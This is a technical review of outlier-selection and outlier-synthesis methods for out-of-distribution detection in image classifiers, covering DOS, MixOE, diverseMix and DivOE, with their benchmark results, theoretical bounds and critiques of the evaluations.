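Plain OE, which draws its outliers at random, makes the advantage of DOS on ImageNet-10 less clear. OE had an FPR95 of 23.8% and almost the same AUROC as DOS (96.72% against 96.76%). Changing the loss while keeping random outliers thus lowered FPR95 by 4.7 points, more than half of the 7.8-point reduction that DOS achieved by changing the selection. On iNaturalist, a test set of plants and animals, OE did slightly better than DOS.

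DOS keeps its advantage when the energy loss replaces the absent-category loss. On CIFAR-100 and TI-300K, FPR95 was 29.4% for DOS, 37.7% for random selection, 55.7% for POEM and 84.7% for greedy selection. Greedy selection's AUROC was 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. DOS lowered FPR95 by 8.3 points compared with random selection, about half the 15.5-point reduction with the absent-category loss.

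DOS also helped a large pretrained model. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, which was pretrained on a broad collection of captioned images, for ten epochs on ImageNet-10. The FPR95 was 9.5% for the best method without outliers, 7.4% with greedy selection, 5.7% with random selection, 4.1% with OE and 3.4% with DOS. DOS had the lowest error on all four test sets, but the choice of outliers can reduce the error much less when the starting model is already strong.

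### Pool size and computing time

On ImageNet-10, cutting the pool to a quarter of its size raised the FPR95 of DOS only from 20.7% to 22.0%, while that of greedy selection rose from 52.6% to 66.2%. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that DOS is robust to the size of the pool. But a quarter of that pool is still more than 300,000 images. If they removed images at random, nearly all of the 990 categories would remain, so the experiment would have reduced the number of images much more than their variety. Yao and colleagues found that this kind of reduction does little harm to other methods too.

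Clustering takes up 12% of each training step on CIFAR-100 with TI-300K (0.046 of 0.384 seconds). But networks trained with DOS approached their final AUROC early in training, while those trained with random or greedy selection were still improving at the 100th epoch. Jiang and colleagues argue that stopping training earlier can make up for the time spent on clustering.

This is less clear for ImageNet-10, where K-means takes 4.5 seconds per step. At about 200 steps per epoch, clustering alone would add about 25 hours over 100 epochs. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of candidates, since the pool is about a hundred times the size of the ID training set.

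### How much of the gain comes from variety

Unlike random selection, DOS spreads the outliers over clusters and picks a difficult one from each. A direct test of variety would keep the clusters but choose at random within them. Jiang and colleagues report results for random selection, for difficulty alone, and for clusters and difficulty together, but their main comparison doesn't include clusters alone. Their experiment with six groups did draw evenly from clusters, but it compared this with drawing from a single cluster, not with a random draw from the whole pool.

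Their tests of other clustering algorithms give some indirect evidence. All of these scores are for ImageNet-10:

| Selection | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty alone (NTOM) | 52.6% | 94.6% |
| K-means++ seeding | 48.2% | 95.1% |
| Agglomerative clustering | 38.4% | 95.2% |
| Random | 28.5% | 95.8% |
| Spherical K-means | 24.1% | 96.5% |
| K-means (DOS) | 20.7% | 96.8% |

K-means++ seeding, normally used to choose the starting centres for K-means, picks points one at a time and favours those far from the points already picked, which spreads them out. Yet its FPR95 was almost 20 points higher than that of random selection and close to that of selection by difficulty alone. This suggests that spread alone does not explain the success of DOS.

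The result for agglomerative clustering is even more puzzling. This method starts with every outlier in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters. Jiang and colleagues cite Ward's method, a version that chooses each merger to keep the sum of squared distances within clusters small. K-means minimises the same quantity, so the clusters should be broadly similar, but FPR95 was 17.7 points higher with agglomerative clustering. Spherical K-means, which differs from DOS mainly in also rescaling the centres to length 1, came much closer to DOS.

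One possible explanation is that isolated images hurt performance. Seeding favours them because they are far from everything else, and agglomerative clustering can leave them in tiny clusters, each of which contributes an outlier to every batch. K-means tends to place more of its centres where there are many images. If this explanation is right, a selection would be useful because it represents the pool well. Nobody has tested this directly, and the definition of δ would reward isolated images.

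Near-duplicates of the ID images, a problem ATOM encountered in Tiny Images, may account for part of the gap between DOS and greedy selection on TI-300K. A greedy rule can fill whole batches with these images, whereas DOS takes only one image from each cluster, which limits the harm a group of near-duplicates can do. The ImageNet-RC results fit this explanation, because that pool has far fewer near-duplicates and greedy selection did about as well as random selection there. The ImageNet-10 results do not fit it, because greedy selection still did very badly even though the pool and the ID data share no classes.

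Jiang and colleagues also found that detection got worse as they reduced the number of clusters. Sharifi and colleagues saw the same in GReg+, a successor to DOS that clusters normalised features in the same way but measures difficulty by energy. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 fell from 59.0% with 16 clusters to 46.4% with 32 and 30.6% with 64. GReg+ takes two outliers from each cluster, the one that looks most like ID data and the one that looks least like it. The network learns to reject the first, while a penalty on sudden changes in the score keeps the score consistent around the second.

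On CIFAR-10, however, using more clusters did not lower FPR95, which was 9.9% with 16 clusters, 12.1% with 32 and 11.3% with 64. Sharifi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is simple enough for the network to learn what it needs from the pool without careful selection. Both methods take a fixed number of outliers from each cluster, so fewer clusters may also mean fewer outliers per batch. If so, these experiments vary the number of outliers as well as their variety.

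GReg+ supports the basic approach. Without its penalty on sudden changes, it uses little more than clusters and energy scores, and it reached 31.8% on CIFAR-100 in that form. Sharifi and colleagues ran the original DOS code on the same type of network and got 34.9%. That is worse than the 24.4% Jiang and colleagues had reported for DOS, but far better than the 59.3% Sharifi and colleagues measured for POEM.

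Training a network to be unsure about many kinds of input may also harm it in ways that accuracy on ordinary ID images does not show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that show known classes under changed conditions. The experiment did not compare varied outliers with narrow ones, so it is unclear whether wider coverage makes the drop larger.

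The same paper found that outlier exposure improved detection on most test sets with new categories but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from natural photographs. DOS can select outliers from every region of a pool, but no selection method can add images like handwritten digits to a pool that has none.

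## The case for making new outliers by mixing images

Developers could fill the gaps in a pool by collecting more images, but they would first need to know what is missing. Mixing avoids this problem by making new outliers from existing images. It builds on Mixup, which trains ordinary classifiers on pixel-by-pixel weighted averages of two images.

MixOE (mixture outlier exposure) mixes outliers with ID images, producing images partway between the pool and the known classes. DiverseMix mixes outliers with each other to produce kinds of outliers that the pool does not contain.

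### The gap that web outliers leave

MixOE targets near novelty. A bird classifier in a nature app, for instance, will probably receive photos of unfamiliar birds far more often than photos of tractors. In *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023) note that detectors could already separate horses from trucks almost perfectly but struggled to separate classes as similar as different models of commercial aircraft.

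In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) built four tests of this kind. For each test, they trained a classifier on some classes of a specialised dataset and held out the rest as near novelty. Images from the other three datasets served as far novelty.

| Dataset | Known classes | Held-out classes | Training images (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 90 | 10 | 5,400 |
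| Cars | 150 | 46 | 5,600 |
| Butterflies | 150 | 50 | 6,900 |
| North American birds | 200 | 55 | 7,300 |

They divided each dataset at random in three different ways and averaged the results. (The paper's overview gives 12 held-out aircraft classes, but its lists contain 10.)

The narrow classes avoid an ambiguity in the CIFAR tests. It is debatable whether a classifier with a class for cats should flag a leopard as novel or label it a cat, but a species that a bird classifier was not trained on is clearly novel.

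The outlier pool was WebVision, a collection of photographs found by searching Google and Flickr for the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, which left 1.95 million. Training used at most 70,000 of these. The filter keeps the novel classes out of the outliers but not out of pretraining, because the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds and vehicles.

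Existing methods did well on far novelty and badly on near novelty. On the first split of each dataset, most rejected around 80% or more of the far images at the usual threshold. On three of the four datasets, nearly all rejected 30% or less of the near images. OE and energy training did not reliably beat MSP on near novelty, even though MSP uses no outliers.

Selecting difficult outliers did not solve the problem either. With ATOM-style selection, the average TNR95 on near novelty was 18.3% for aircraft, 51.2% for cars and 20.1% for birds. Plain OE did slightly better, with 20.1%, 52.5% and 21.4%. Selection was ahead only on butterflies, by 31.7% to 31.0%. A pool that lacks the right images would explain these results, although Zhang and colleagues did not test selection for variety.

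To see where the gap lies, they plotted the images in the feature space of a classifier trained only on ID data. They added a layer that compresses the network's 2,048 features to two and trained it only on ID images, so that the outliers could not influence the map. Far-novelty images fell in a fairly compact region, mostly away from the ID clusters. The web outliers surrounded this region, which would explain why training on them helps with far novelty even when they show none of the same objects. Near-novelty images were spread over a much wider area that the web outliers did not cover, and many fell close to the ID clusters or inside them.

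A two-dimensional map loses most of the information in the full 2,048 dimensions, so points that overlap on it may be far apart in the full space. The map makes the explanation plausible but is weaker evidence for the exact shape of the gap. It also suggests a limit on how much any outliers can help, because a novel bird whose features lie inside a known species' cluster will be hard to reject without also rejecting that species.

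### How MixOE mixes an outlier with an ID image

MixOE takes an ID image x_in with label y_in and an outlier x_out, and combines them with a weight λ between 0 and 1. Linear mixing averages the pixels:

x̃ = λ x_in + (1 − λ) x_out

Cut mixing, which comes from CutMix, pastes a patch of one image onto the other, and λ is the share of the picture that comes from the ID image. In both cases, a high λ gives an image close to the known class, and a low λ gives one close to an ordinary web outlier.

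A half-and-half mixture of a robin and a sofa is neither a clear robin nor a clear outlier, so MixOE trains the network towards a target in between:

ỹ = λ y_in + (1 − λ) U

Here y_in gives probability 1 to the correct class, and U is the uniform distribution over the K known classes. The target confidence is therefore λ + (1 − λ)/K. With 200 classes, as in the bird test, the targets are:

| Weight of the ID image (λ) | Target for its class | Target for each other class |
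|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.5025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.1045 | 0.0045 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

Plain OE uses only the last row for its outliers. It trains the network to be confident on robins and unsure on sofas, but doesn't specify how confidence should change between them. MixOE trains the network's confidence to fall steadily from one to the other. If a novel thrush has features between the two, the network should then be less confident on it than on a robin, which makes the detector more likely to flag it.

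The full loss adds the cross-entropy on mixed images to the usual classification loss:

loss = average over ID images of H(y, p(x)) + β × average over mixtures of H(ỹ, p(x̃))

For each batch, the method draws the mixing weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every weight is equally likely. Larger values of α favour even mixtures, and smaller ones favour mixtures dominated by one image. Zhang and colleagues tuned α and β on held-out ID images and held-out web outliers, without using near novelty. They chose β = 5 throughout and α = 1 or 2.

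The target has a weakness with cut mixing because it depends on how much of the picture comes from the ID image, not on how much of the bird is visible. If a patch of sofa covers half the picture but hides only sky, the target confidence drops to about 50% even though the whole robin is still visible. A much smaller patch over the robin's head and breast could hide everything that identifies it, yet the target would stay high. These errors may partly cancel out over many random patches, and the results for cut mixing suggest that they do little harm.

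### Results on the four tests

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 90 epochs on ID data and then fine-tuned it for ten with each outlier method. MixOE used 32 outliers per batch and OE used 64, so MixOE's gains do not come from training on more outliers. The figures below are TNR95 averages over the three splits, calculated from the scores in the paper. Higher is better.

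| Test | OE, near | MixOE linear, near | MixOE cut, near | OE, far | MixOE linear, far | MixOE cut, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 20.1% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 98.8% | 91.2% | 99.3% |
| Cars | 52.5% | 63.0% | 68.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Butterflies | 31.0% | 38.5% | 40.2% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| Birds | 21.4% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 98.0% | 86.3% | 91.9% |

Cut mixing raised near-novelty TNR95 on every dataset, by 9.4 points for aircraft, 16.4 for cars, 9.2 for butterflies and 5.3 for birds. On far novelty it matched OE for three datasets and was 6.1 points worse for birds. In the bird test, OE wrongly accepted 2.0% of the far images, while MixOE accepted 8.1% with cut mixing, about four times as many, and 13.7% with linear mixing. A developer who expects mostly far novelty would do better with OE for birds.

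Near novelty also remains hard to detect. With either form of mixing, the bird classifier still accepted almost three quarters of the images of unknown species. Cut mixing improved AUROC over OE by only 2 to 3 points.

Despite the average gain, results for aircraft varied between splits. On the third split, linear mixing had the same near-novelty TNR95 as OE (16.5%), slightly below MSP (18.5%). Each aircraft split has only about 330 near-novelty images from ten classes, so a few unusually easy or difficult aircraft can change the score a lot. For cars, both forms of mixing beat OE by at least 8 points on every split.

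MixOE also raised accuracy on the known classes compared with ordinary training, by an average of 1.1 points with cut mixing and 0.9 with linear mixing, while OE lowered it by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixtures close to the ID data work as extra training examples, which matters when a class has only a few dozen images. The benefit might well be smaller on datasets with thousands of images per class.

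Researchers still use these tests. *Dual Feature Decoupling for Fine-Grained OOD Detection* (2026) evaluates its method on the same four datasets with the same filtered pool.

### How much of the gain needs outliers

Mixing has effects of its own, whatever the images. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained networks on mixtures of two ID images, with no outliers. If MixOE worked only by filling the gap between the pool and the known classes, these networks should not have improved much. But they did improve on near novelty:

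| Gain in near-novelty TNR95 over MSP | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut mixing of two ID images | +3.5 | +9.1 | +2.4 | +2.3 |
| Cut mixing of an ID image and an outlier | +8.0 | +12.8 | +7.4 | +4.3 |

Mixing without outliers achieved between a third and about 70% of MixOE's gain, depending on the dataset. Outliers clearly add to the gain, but much of the improvement for cars seems to come from mixing itself.

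Zhang and colleagues explain this in terms of coverage too. Mixtures of two birds of different species also spread into the space between the ID clusters. But the target for a mixture of two ID images is divided between two classes, so its confidence never falls below 50%, even if the mixture's features are far from every cluster, whereas the confidence in MixOE's targets goes down to 1/K. This would explain why mixing ID images rarely helped with far novelty, and why cut mixing of ID images reduced far-novelty TNR95 on all four datasets, by as much as 12.2 points for cars.

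More recent results with ordinary Mixup are also discouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports that training with Mixup lowered AUROC by 3.6 points for MSP, 15.3 for energy scores and 21.0 for ODIN, a method that rescales the logits before the softmax. KNN, which measures how far an input's features are from those of the training images, gained 2.5 points, and the paper's own method gained 6.4. The effect of Mixup thus depends heavily on the detector's scoring method, and a gain under MSP with one dataset may not carry over to another detector.

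*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) argues that mixtures of ID images stay within the ID distribution and so do not cover enough of the input space. It adds artificial outlier features sampled from the unlikely parts of a Gaussian fitted to the training data. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) finds that Mixup is fast but performs poorly. It proposes swapping randomly chosen feature dimensions instead of averaging whole inputs.

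Zhang and colleagues tried the simpler approach of combining the two existing techniques, using ordinary Mixup on the ID images and ordinary OE on the outliers, but it failed badly. Accuracy fell by up to 10%, and TNR95 was as much as 10% below MSP on far novelty and 20% below it on near novelty.

They attribute the failure to contradictory targets. Some mixtures of two ID images have almost the same features as some web outliers. With 200 classes, an even mixture of a robin and a wren has a target of 50% for each of the two species, while OE's target for a web outlier with similar features is 0.5% for every species. The network cannot satisfy both targets. MixOE largely avoids this conflict because all its mixtures follow a single rule, in which confidence falls as the outlier's share rises.

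### Mixing logits instead of pixels

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, move the mixing from the network's input to its output. They run the ID image and the outlier through the network separately and average the two sets of logits:

f̃ = λ f(x_in) + (1 − λ) f(x_out)

The training target for f̃ is the same as MixOE's. The reasoning for mixing logits is that ID images and outliers are easier to tell apart by their logits than by their pixels, so this should produce smoother transitions between classes.

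Mixing logits, however, does not create a new image. The network processes only the original ID images and outliers, so this loss does not directly constrain its behaviour on anything between them. If the purpose of mixing is to cover a region that the pool misses, mixing logits instead of images loses the main benefit.

Shinohara and colleagues also propose a consistency term that brings mixed images back:

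‖ f̃ − f(x̃) ‖

It penalises the network when its logits for a mixed image x̃ differ from the mixture of the two separate sets of logits. They tested both losses with and without this term on three of the MixOE datasets. With α = 1, the results were:

| Method | Birds, FPR95 | Aircraft, FPR95 | Butterflies, FPR95 | Birds, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 84.9% |
| MixOE + consistency | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 79.6% |
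| Logit mixing | 12.8% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 82.8% |
| Logit mixing + consistency | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 81.5% |

Logit mixing alone was worse than MixOE on all three datasets. The improvement comes from the consistency term, which also helped MixOE on two of the three datasets but reduced MixOE's accuracy on birds by more than five points.

This drawback probably arises because the network can reduce the consistency term simply by making all its logits smaller. Shinohara and colleagues found that the term shrinks the logits overall and pushes those of outliers towards zero. They suggest that the network then preserves less of the structure that separates the known classes.

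They also varied α from 0.1 to 10, and MixOE had its lowest FPR95 at α = 0.3 on all three datasets. At that setting, most mixtures consist mainly of one image, so equal blends are evidently not the most useful for detection. Accuracy tended to be higher at larger values of α.

Probably none of these scores measure near novelty. Zhang and colleagues' TNR95 scores for MixOE on these datasets imply an FPR95 of 54% to 84% on held-out classes, compared with 1% to 4% in the rerun. The rerun's scores are even better than those Zhang and colleagues obtained with linear mixing on far novelty. Shinohara and colleagues say they used the held-out classes as OOD data and do not discuss the difference.

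The accuracy scores suggest that the rerun used the validation sets rather than the test sets. Allowing for rounding, every bird accuracy score is a multiple of 0.125%, as it would be with 800 images. Zhang and colleagues' bird test set has about 8,500 ID images, but their validation set has about 810, which becomes 800 if the images are split into batches of 32 and the incomplete last batch is dropped. The aircraft and butterfly scores fit the validation sets in the same way. In the original MixOE setup, the OOD images for validation are web images from the same source as the training outliers. If the rerun used those as well, its near-perfect scores show only that the networks recognise more of the kind of outlier they trained on.

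### How diverseMix mixes outliers with each other

DiverseMix, which Yao and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, leaves the ID images out of the mixture. It combines two outliers:

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

Both of the images being mixed are outliers, so the method treats the mixture as an outlier too and needs no intermediate target. A pool of vehicles and furniture can therefore also supply blends, such as a tractor mixed with a sofa.

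Ordinary Mixup would draw λ from Beta(α, α), which gives both images the same weight on average. DiverseMix adapts the distribution to the pair:

λ ~ Beta(s_i α, s_j α)

Here s_i and s_j are scores for the two outliers, based on the current model's output. The average weight of x_i is s_i/(s_i + s_j), so an outlier with three times the score of its partner makes up three quarters of the mixture on average. λ stays close to that average when both scores are large, but when both are small, most mixtures are almost identical to one of the two images. Because the model changes during training, the same pair can produce different mixtures at different stages.

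### What the three theorems prove

Yao and colleagues support the method with a definition and three theorems. They call one set of outliers more diverse than another if it covers everything the other covers and more. Jiang and colleagues, in contrast, define diversity for DOS by how far apart the selected outliers are. Under Yao and colleagues' definition, adding one new kind of outlier always increases diversity, even if it closely resembles the existing ones.

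**Theorem 1** gives an upper bound on a detector's error with real inputs. In simplified form:

real error ≤ training error + distance from an ideal detector + shift error + remaining terms

The training error is the share of mistakes on ID images and auxiliary outliers. The second term measures how far the trained detector is from one ideal for the training data. The remaining terms depend on the number of training examples, the flexibility of the network and the lowest error any detector could achieve.

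The shift error is the part that depends on coverage. Many detectors can be ideal for the training data and still disagree about inputs unlike any in it. The shift error is how often the worst of these detectors disagrees with the best detector for real inputs.

By Theorem 2, a more diverse set of outliers cannot make this bound worse. Suppose set B contains all of set A and more. Any detector ideal for B must handle everything in A correctly, so it is ideal for A too. Moving from A to B can therefore remove detectors from the list of ideal ones but cannot add any. The worst detector left on the list is at most as bad as the worst one before, so the shift error stays the same or falls.

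Theorem 3 applies this to mixing. The supporting lemma shows that mixtures fall outside the original set of outliers, so the originals and mixtures together cover more than the originals alone. By Theorem 2, the bound then cannot get worse.

To illustrate the shift error, suppose half the inputs to the classifier of cats, dogs and horses are ID, and the OOD half is 40% vehicles, 30% furniture and 30% zebras. The training outliers include only vehicles and furniture, and the network makes no errors on its training data. The worst detector that fits these data accepts every zebra as ID, and zebras are 15% of all inputs, so the shift error is 15%. Adding zebras to the training outliers would reduce the error to zero, but adding lamps would leave it at 15%, because rejecting lamps does not force a detector to reject zebras.

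### What the theorems leave open

The theorems limit how large the error can be, but they do not show that more diverse outliers reduce it, because the actual error can rise while the upper bound falls or stays the same. In the example, a network trained on vehicles and furniture might reject 80% of the zebras, for an error of 3% of all inputs. After lamps are added to the outliers, it might reject only 60% of the zebras, for an error of 6%. The theorem permits this because both figures are well below the bound of 15%, even though the error has doubled. Different detectors can fit the same training data. Real networks are not the worst of these, and the theorem does not describe which one training produces.

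Theorem 2 also requires the other terms in the bound to stay the same. A wider range of outliers may be harder to learn, and the increase in training error could outweigh the reduction in shift error.

Yao and colleagues' definition of diversity is little help in choosing a limited number of outliers, because it can compare two sets only when one contains the other. In the earlier example with six candidates, the greedy set and the DOS set each include an outlier that the other lacks, so neither counts as more diverse, although the DOS set is plainly more spread out. The theorem ranks the whole pool at least as high as any selection from it, so it gives no reason to prefer DOS or greedy selection. The better evidence for variety in a limited set is Yao and colleagues' experiment, in which they reduced the number of categories while keeping the number of outliers constant.

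The most serious gap is that the argument needs the mixtures to remain OOD, but the lemma shows only that they fall outside the original set of outliers. Suppose the features of the ID data fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and two outliers lie on opposite sides of it, at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Their mixture lies at (6λ − 3, 0), which is inside the circle whenever λ is between 1/3 and 2/3. If every λ is equally likely, a third of the mixtures of these two outliers land among the ID data. Training the network to reject them would teach it to reject known classes. In terms of Theorem 2, this would remove the correct detectors from the list of ideal ones.

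This problem is worst when outliers surround the ID data, as ATOM's theory requires for good coverage. It may be uncommon with real photographs, because the average of a tractor and a sofa rarely looks like a horse, but one would have to check this for each kind of data. MixOE is less prone to the problem because its targets stay high for mixtures that are mostly an ID image.

### DiverseMix in experiments

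Yao and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on the common benchmarks and on larger, more difficult ones. On ImageNet-200, the 200-class version of ImageNet in OpenOOD, the gain was on far novelty. Mixing did not help on near novelty, where FPR95 was 59.8% with diverseMix and 59.1% with plain OE.

The paper also compares Mixup with other ways of altering outliers, including CutMix and colour jitter, which randomly changes an image's colours. Two tables give different scores for these alternatives, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit depends on Mixup. A simpler transformation might provide part of it.

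The ImageNet-200 result is consistent with how the method works. It blends outliers with each other but does nothing to move the blends towards the known classes, so they may fill gaps among the web outliers and still miss the region where near novelty lies. MixOE reaches that region by including an ID image in every mixture. DivOE, which also makes new outliers, instead alters a single outlier to bring it closer to the decision boundary.

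## The case for pushing outliers towards the boundary

Selection can only find difficult outliers that the pool already contains. In *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (NeurIPS 2023), Zhu, Yu and colleagues make difficult outliers from ordinary ones. Their method, DivOE, changes an outlier's pixels so that the network is more likely to mistake it for ID data. They call this informative extrapolation because the altered images are difficult ("informative") and lie beyond the original pool. Unlike MixOE, which needs an ID image to move an outlier towards the known classes, DivOE gets the direction from the network's gradient.

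### One training step

DivOE fine-tunes a network that can already classify the ID data. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of ID images and a batch of outliers (128 of each in the CIFAR experiments).
2. Choose a fraction r of the outliers to alter. The default is r = 0.5.
3. Move every pixel of these outliers up or down by a fixed amount, in whichever direction raises the OE loss.
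4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the outliers have had five changes.
6. Update the network on the ID images, the unaltered outliers and the altered ones together.

If ℓ(x) = H(U, p(x)) is the OE loss for one image, the formula for steps 3 and 4 is

x^(t+1) = Π[ x^(t) + α × sign(∇ℓ(x^(t))) ]

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how each pixel affects the loss, sign keeps only the direction of each effect, and α is the step size. The projection Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The default ε is 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

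The loss in step 6 is

loss = average over ID images of −log p_y(x) + λ × (average of ℓ over unaltered outliers + average of ℓ over altered outliers)

The formula adds two averages, so the altered outliers count as much as the unaltered ones for any r between 0 and 1. Taken literally, it also gives the outliers twice the total weight they have in OE with the same λ.

For example, suppose a two-class linear model for two-pixel images has weights (1, −2). The outlier (0.5, 0.1) then has a logit difference of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the model gives the first class a probability of about 0.574. The OE loss grows as the logit difference moves away from zero, so raising the first pixel and lowering the second increases the loss. A step of 0.05 in each pixel moves the outlier to (0.55, 0.05), which raises the logit difference to 0.45 and the probability to about 0.611.

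The altered outlier also gives a stronger training signal. The slope of the OE loss with respect to the first logit is p − 1/2, which rises from 0.074 to 0.111. If ε is also 0.05, the outlier has moved as far as ε allows. A second step would take it to (0.60, 0.00), and the projection would bring it back to (0.55, 0.05).

The effect is much larger in real images because it adds up over the pixels. In a linear model, one step raises the logit difference by the step size times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the same step would raise the difference by 7.7 if the weights had an average size of 0.05. That is enough to turn a 50% probability into near certainty. Zhu and colleagues found that changes of at most 0.01 per pixel raised the OE loss by 10.84, and changes of at most 0.05 raised it by 18.81.

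An outlier on which the network is already almost unsure has a tiny gradient, but its pixels still move by the full step because DivOE uses only the gradient's sign. DivOE can therefore use the easy outliers that ATOM and POEM would leave out.

### Results against outlier exposure

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet, a standard image network, for ten epochs with Tiny ImageNet as the outlier pool. They tested it on five of the six customary datasets, leaving out the house numbers. These are the average FPR95 scores from 2023, with DivOE's altered outliers added to several existing methods:

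| Method | CIFAR-10 | With DivOE | CIFAR-100 | With DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 13.76% | 11.66% | 27.67% | 24.80% |
| Energy loss | 18.15% | 16.03% | 27.86% | 24.71% |
| NTOM | 17.76% | 15.30% | 27.58% | 25.97% |
| POEM | 17.81% | 15.22% | 26.50% | 25.05% |

On ImageNet, with the larger ImageNet-21K collection as the pool, FPR95 fell from 61.94% with OE to 60.12% with DivOE. AUROC rose by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on ImageNet. The gains over OE are small but larger than the variation between runs, and classification accuracy barely changed. The gain for NTOM on CIFAR-100 is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.88 points without DivOE and 0.74 with it.

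Zhu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across methods, but their detailed results show an exception for MixOE. Adding DivOE to MixOE raised FPR95 from 13.32% to 14.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.46% to 36.72% on CIFAR-100. MixOE already moves outliers towards the ID data, so adding DivOE may have pushed them too far.

The average gain also comes from a single test set, Textures. On CIFAR-100, DivOE lowered FPR95 on Textures from 54.31% to 33.56% but raised it on cropped LSUN from 4.84% to 12.50%. Resized LSUN and iSUN could not show an improvement because OE already made almost no errors on them. Without Textures, the average over the other four test sets is slightly worse with DivOE (22.0%) than with OE (20.5%). On CIFAR-10, it is also worse, by 0.1 points. DivOE therefore clearly improves detection of one kind of far novelty, but the evidence for a general improvement is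 weak.

Each of the five rounds of pixel changes needs an extra pass through the network. On CIFAR-100, a training step took 0.57 seconds with DivOE and 0.22 with OE. With a single round, a DivOE step took 0.41 seconds and still lowered FPR95 to 25.58%.

More recent work has gained far more from the same outliers without altering them. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues followed DivOE's protocol to test a method that changes what the network learns from the outliers' features, and reported an FPR95 of 4.36% on CIFAR-10 and 36.32% on ImageNet. Their scores for OE and DivOE are identical to the 2023 scores, so they were probably copied rather than independently replicated.

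### Gradient steps, random noise and mixup

If DivOE works by making outliers more difficult, other changes to the same half of the batch should help less. Zhu and colleagues tried several:

| Change to half of the outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (OE) | 13.76% | 27.67% |
| CutMix | 13.95% | 28.46% |
| Gradient steps that lower the loss | 13.20% | 27.36% |
| Random noise | 13.19% | 26.16% |
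| Mixup | 12.87% | 25.70% |
| Gradient steps that raise the loss (DivOE) | 11.66% | 24.80% |

In the comparison, steps that make the outliers easier helped only slightly, which supports pushing outliers towards the boundary instead. This result also suggests that the extra weight on outliers in DivOE's formula explains little of its gain.

But part of the gain does not require a gradient. On CIFAR-100, random noise gave about half of DivOE's improvement over OE, and mixup gave about two thirds. The 0.9-point gap between mixup and DivOE is less than twice the standard deviation of DivOE's score. On CIFAR-10, mixup gave less than half of the improvement, so the gradient seems to matter more there.

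Applying mixup or CutMix to outliers in plain OE worked less well. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 27.20% with mixup, almost the same as without it, and 31.14% with CutMix. Keeping some outliers unaltered seems important for DivOE too, since altering all of them gave worse results than plain OE.

### How far to push

The limit ε controls how far an altered outlier can move from the original. These are the FPR95 scores on CIFAR-100 when DivOE alters half of the outliers:

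| ε | Textures | Places365 | Cropped LSUN | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (OE) | 54.31% | 77.18% | 4.84% | 27.29% |
| 0.005 | 40.33% | 78.21% | 9.38% | 25.59% |
| 0.01 | 36.30% | 78.79% | 30.08% | 29.06% |
| 0.05 | 33.56% | 75.14% | 12.50% | 24.29% |
| 0.125 | 41.54% | 73.64% | 9.31% | 24.94% |

Above ε = 0.05 the benefit shrinks, mostly because detection of Textures gets worse. Zhu and colleagues say that a large ε may bring the results back to those of OE, but at 0.125 DivOE still kept most of its gain. The same was true on CIFAR-10, where FPR95 was 13.62% for OE, 11.69% for DivOE at ε = 0.05 and 12.05% for DivOE at ε = 0.125.

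They suggest that heavily altered images lose their content and stop being more informative. This seems to conflict with their measurements of the OE loss, which kept rising overall, to 24.16 above the original at ε = 0.5. By that measure, the images were still getting harder. The network may instead be learning to recognise the heavy noise itself, which would not help it with novel photographs.

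Oddly, the result at ε = 0.01 was worse than OE and worse than the results at both 0.005 and 0.05, because the error on cropped LSUN jumped to 30%. So detection does not simply improve up to one best ε and then worsen, and a developer would have to tune ε without knowing which novelty to expect. Using two strengths in the same batch, 0.05 and 0.125, gave 24.35% on CIFAR-100 and 12.08% on CIFAR-10, no better than 0.05 alone.

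### The resemblance to adversarial training

Adversarial training defends a network against attack by training it on inputs altered to fool it. DivOE alters its outliers with projected gradient descent, the usual algorithm for this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, had already used it on outliers. Their method, ALOE, minimises

average over ID images of max_δ [−log p_y(x + δ)] + λ × average over outliers of max_δ H(U, p(x + δ))

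where δ is a change of at most ε to each pixel. The second term is the same as DivOE's loss on altered outliers. The difference is that ALOE alters everything, including the ID images, while DivOE leaves the ID images and half of the outliers as they are.

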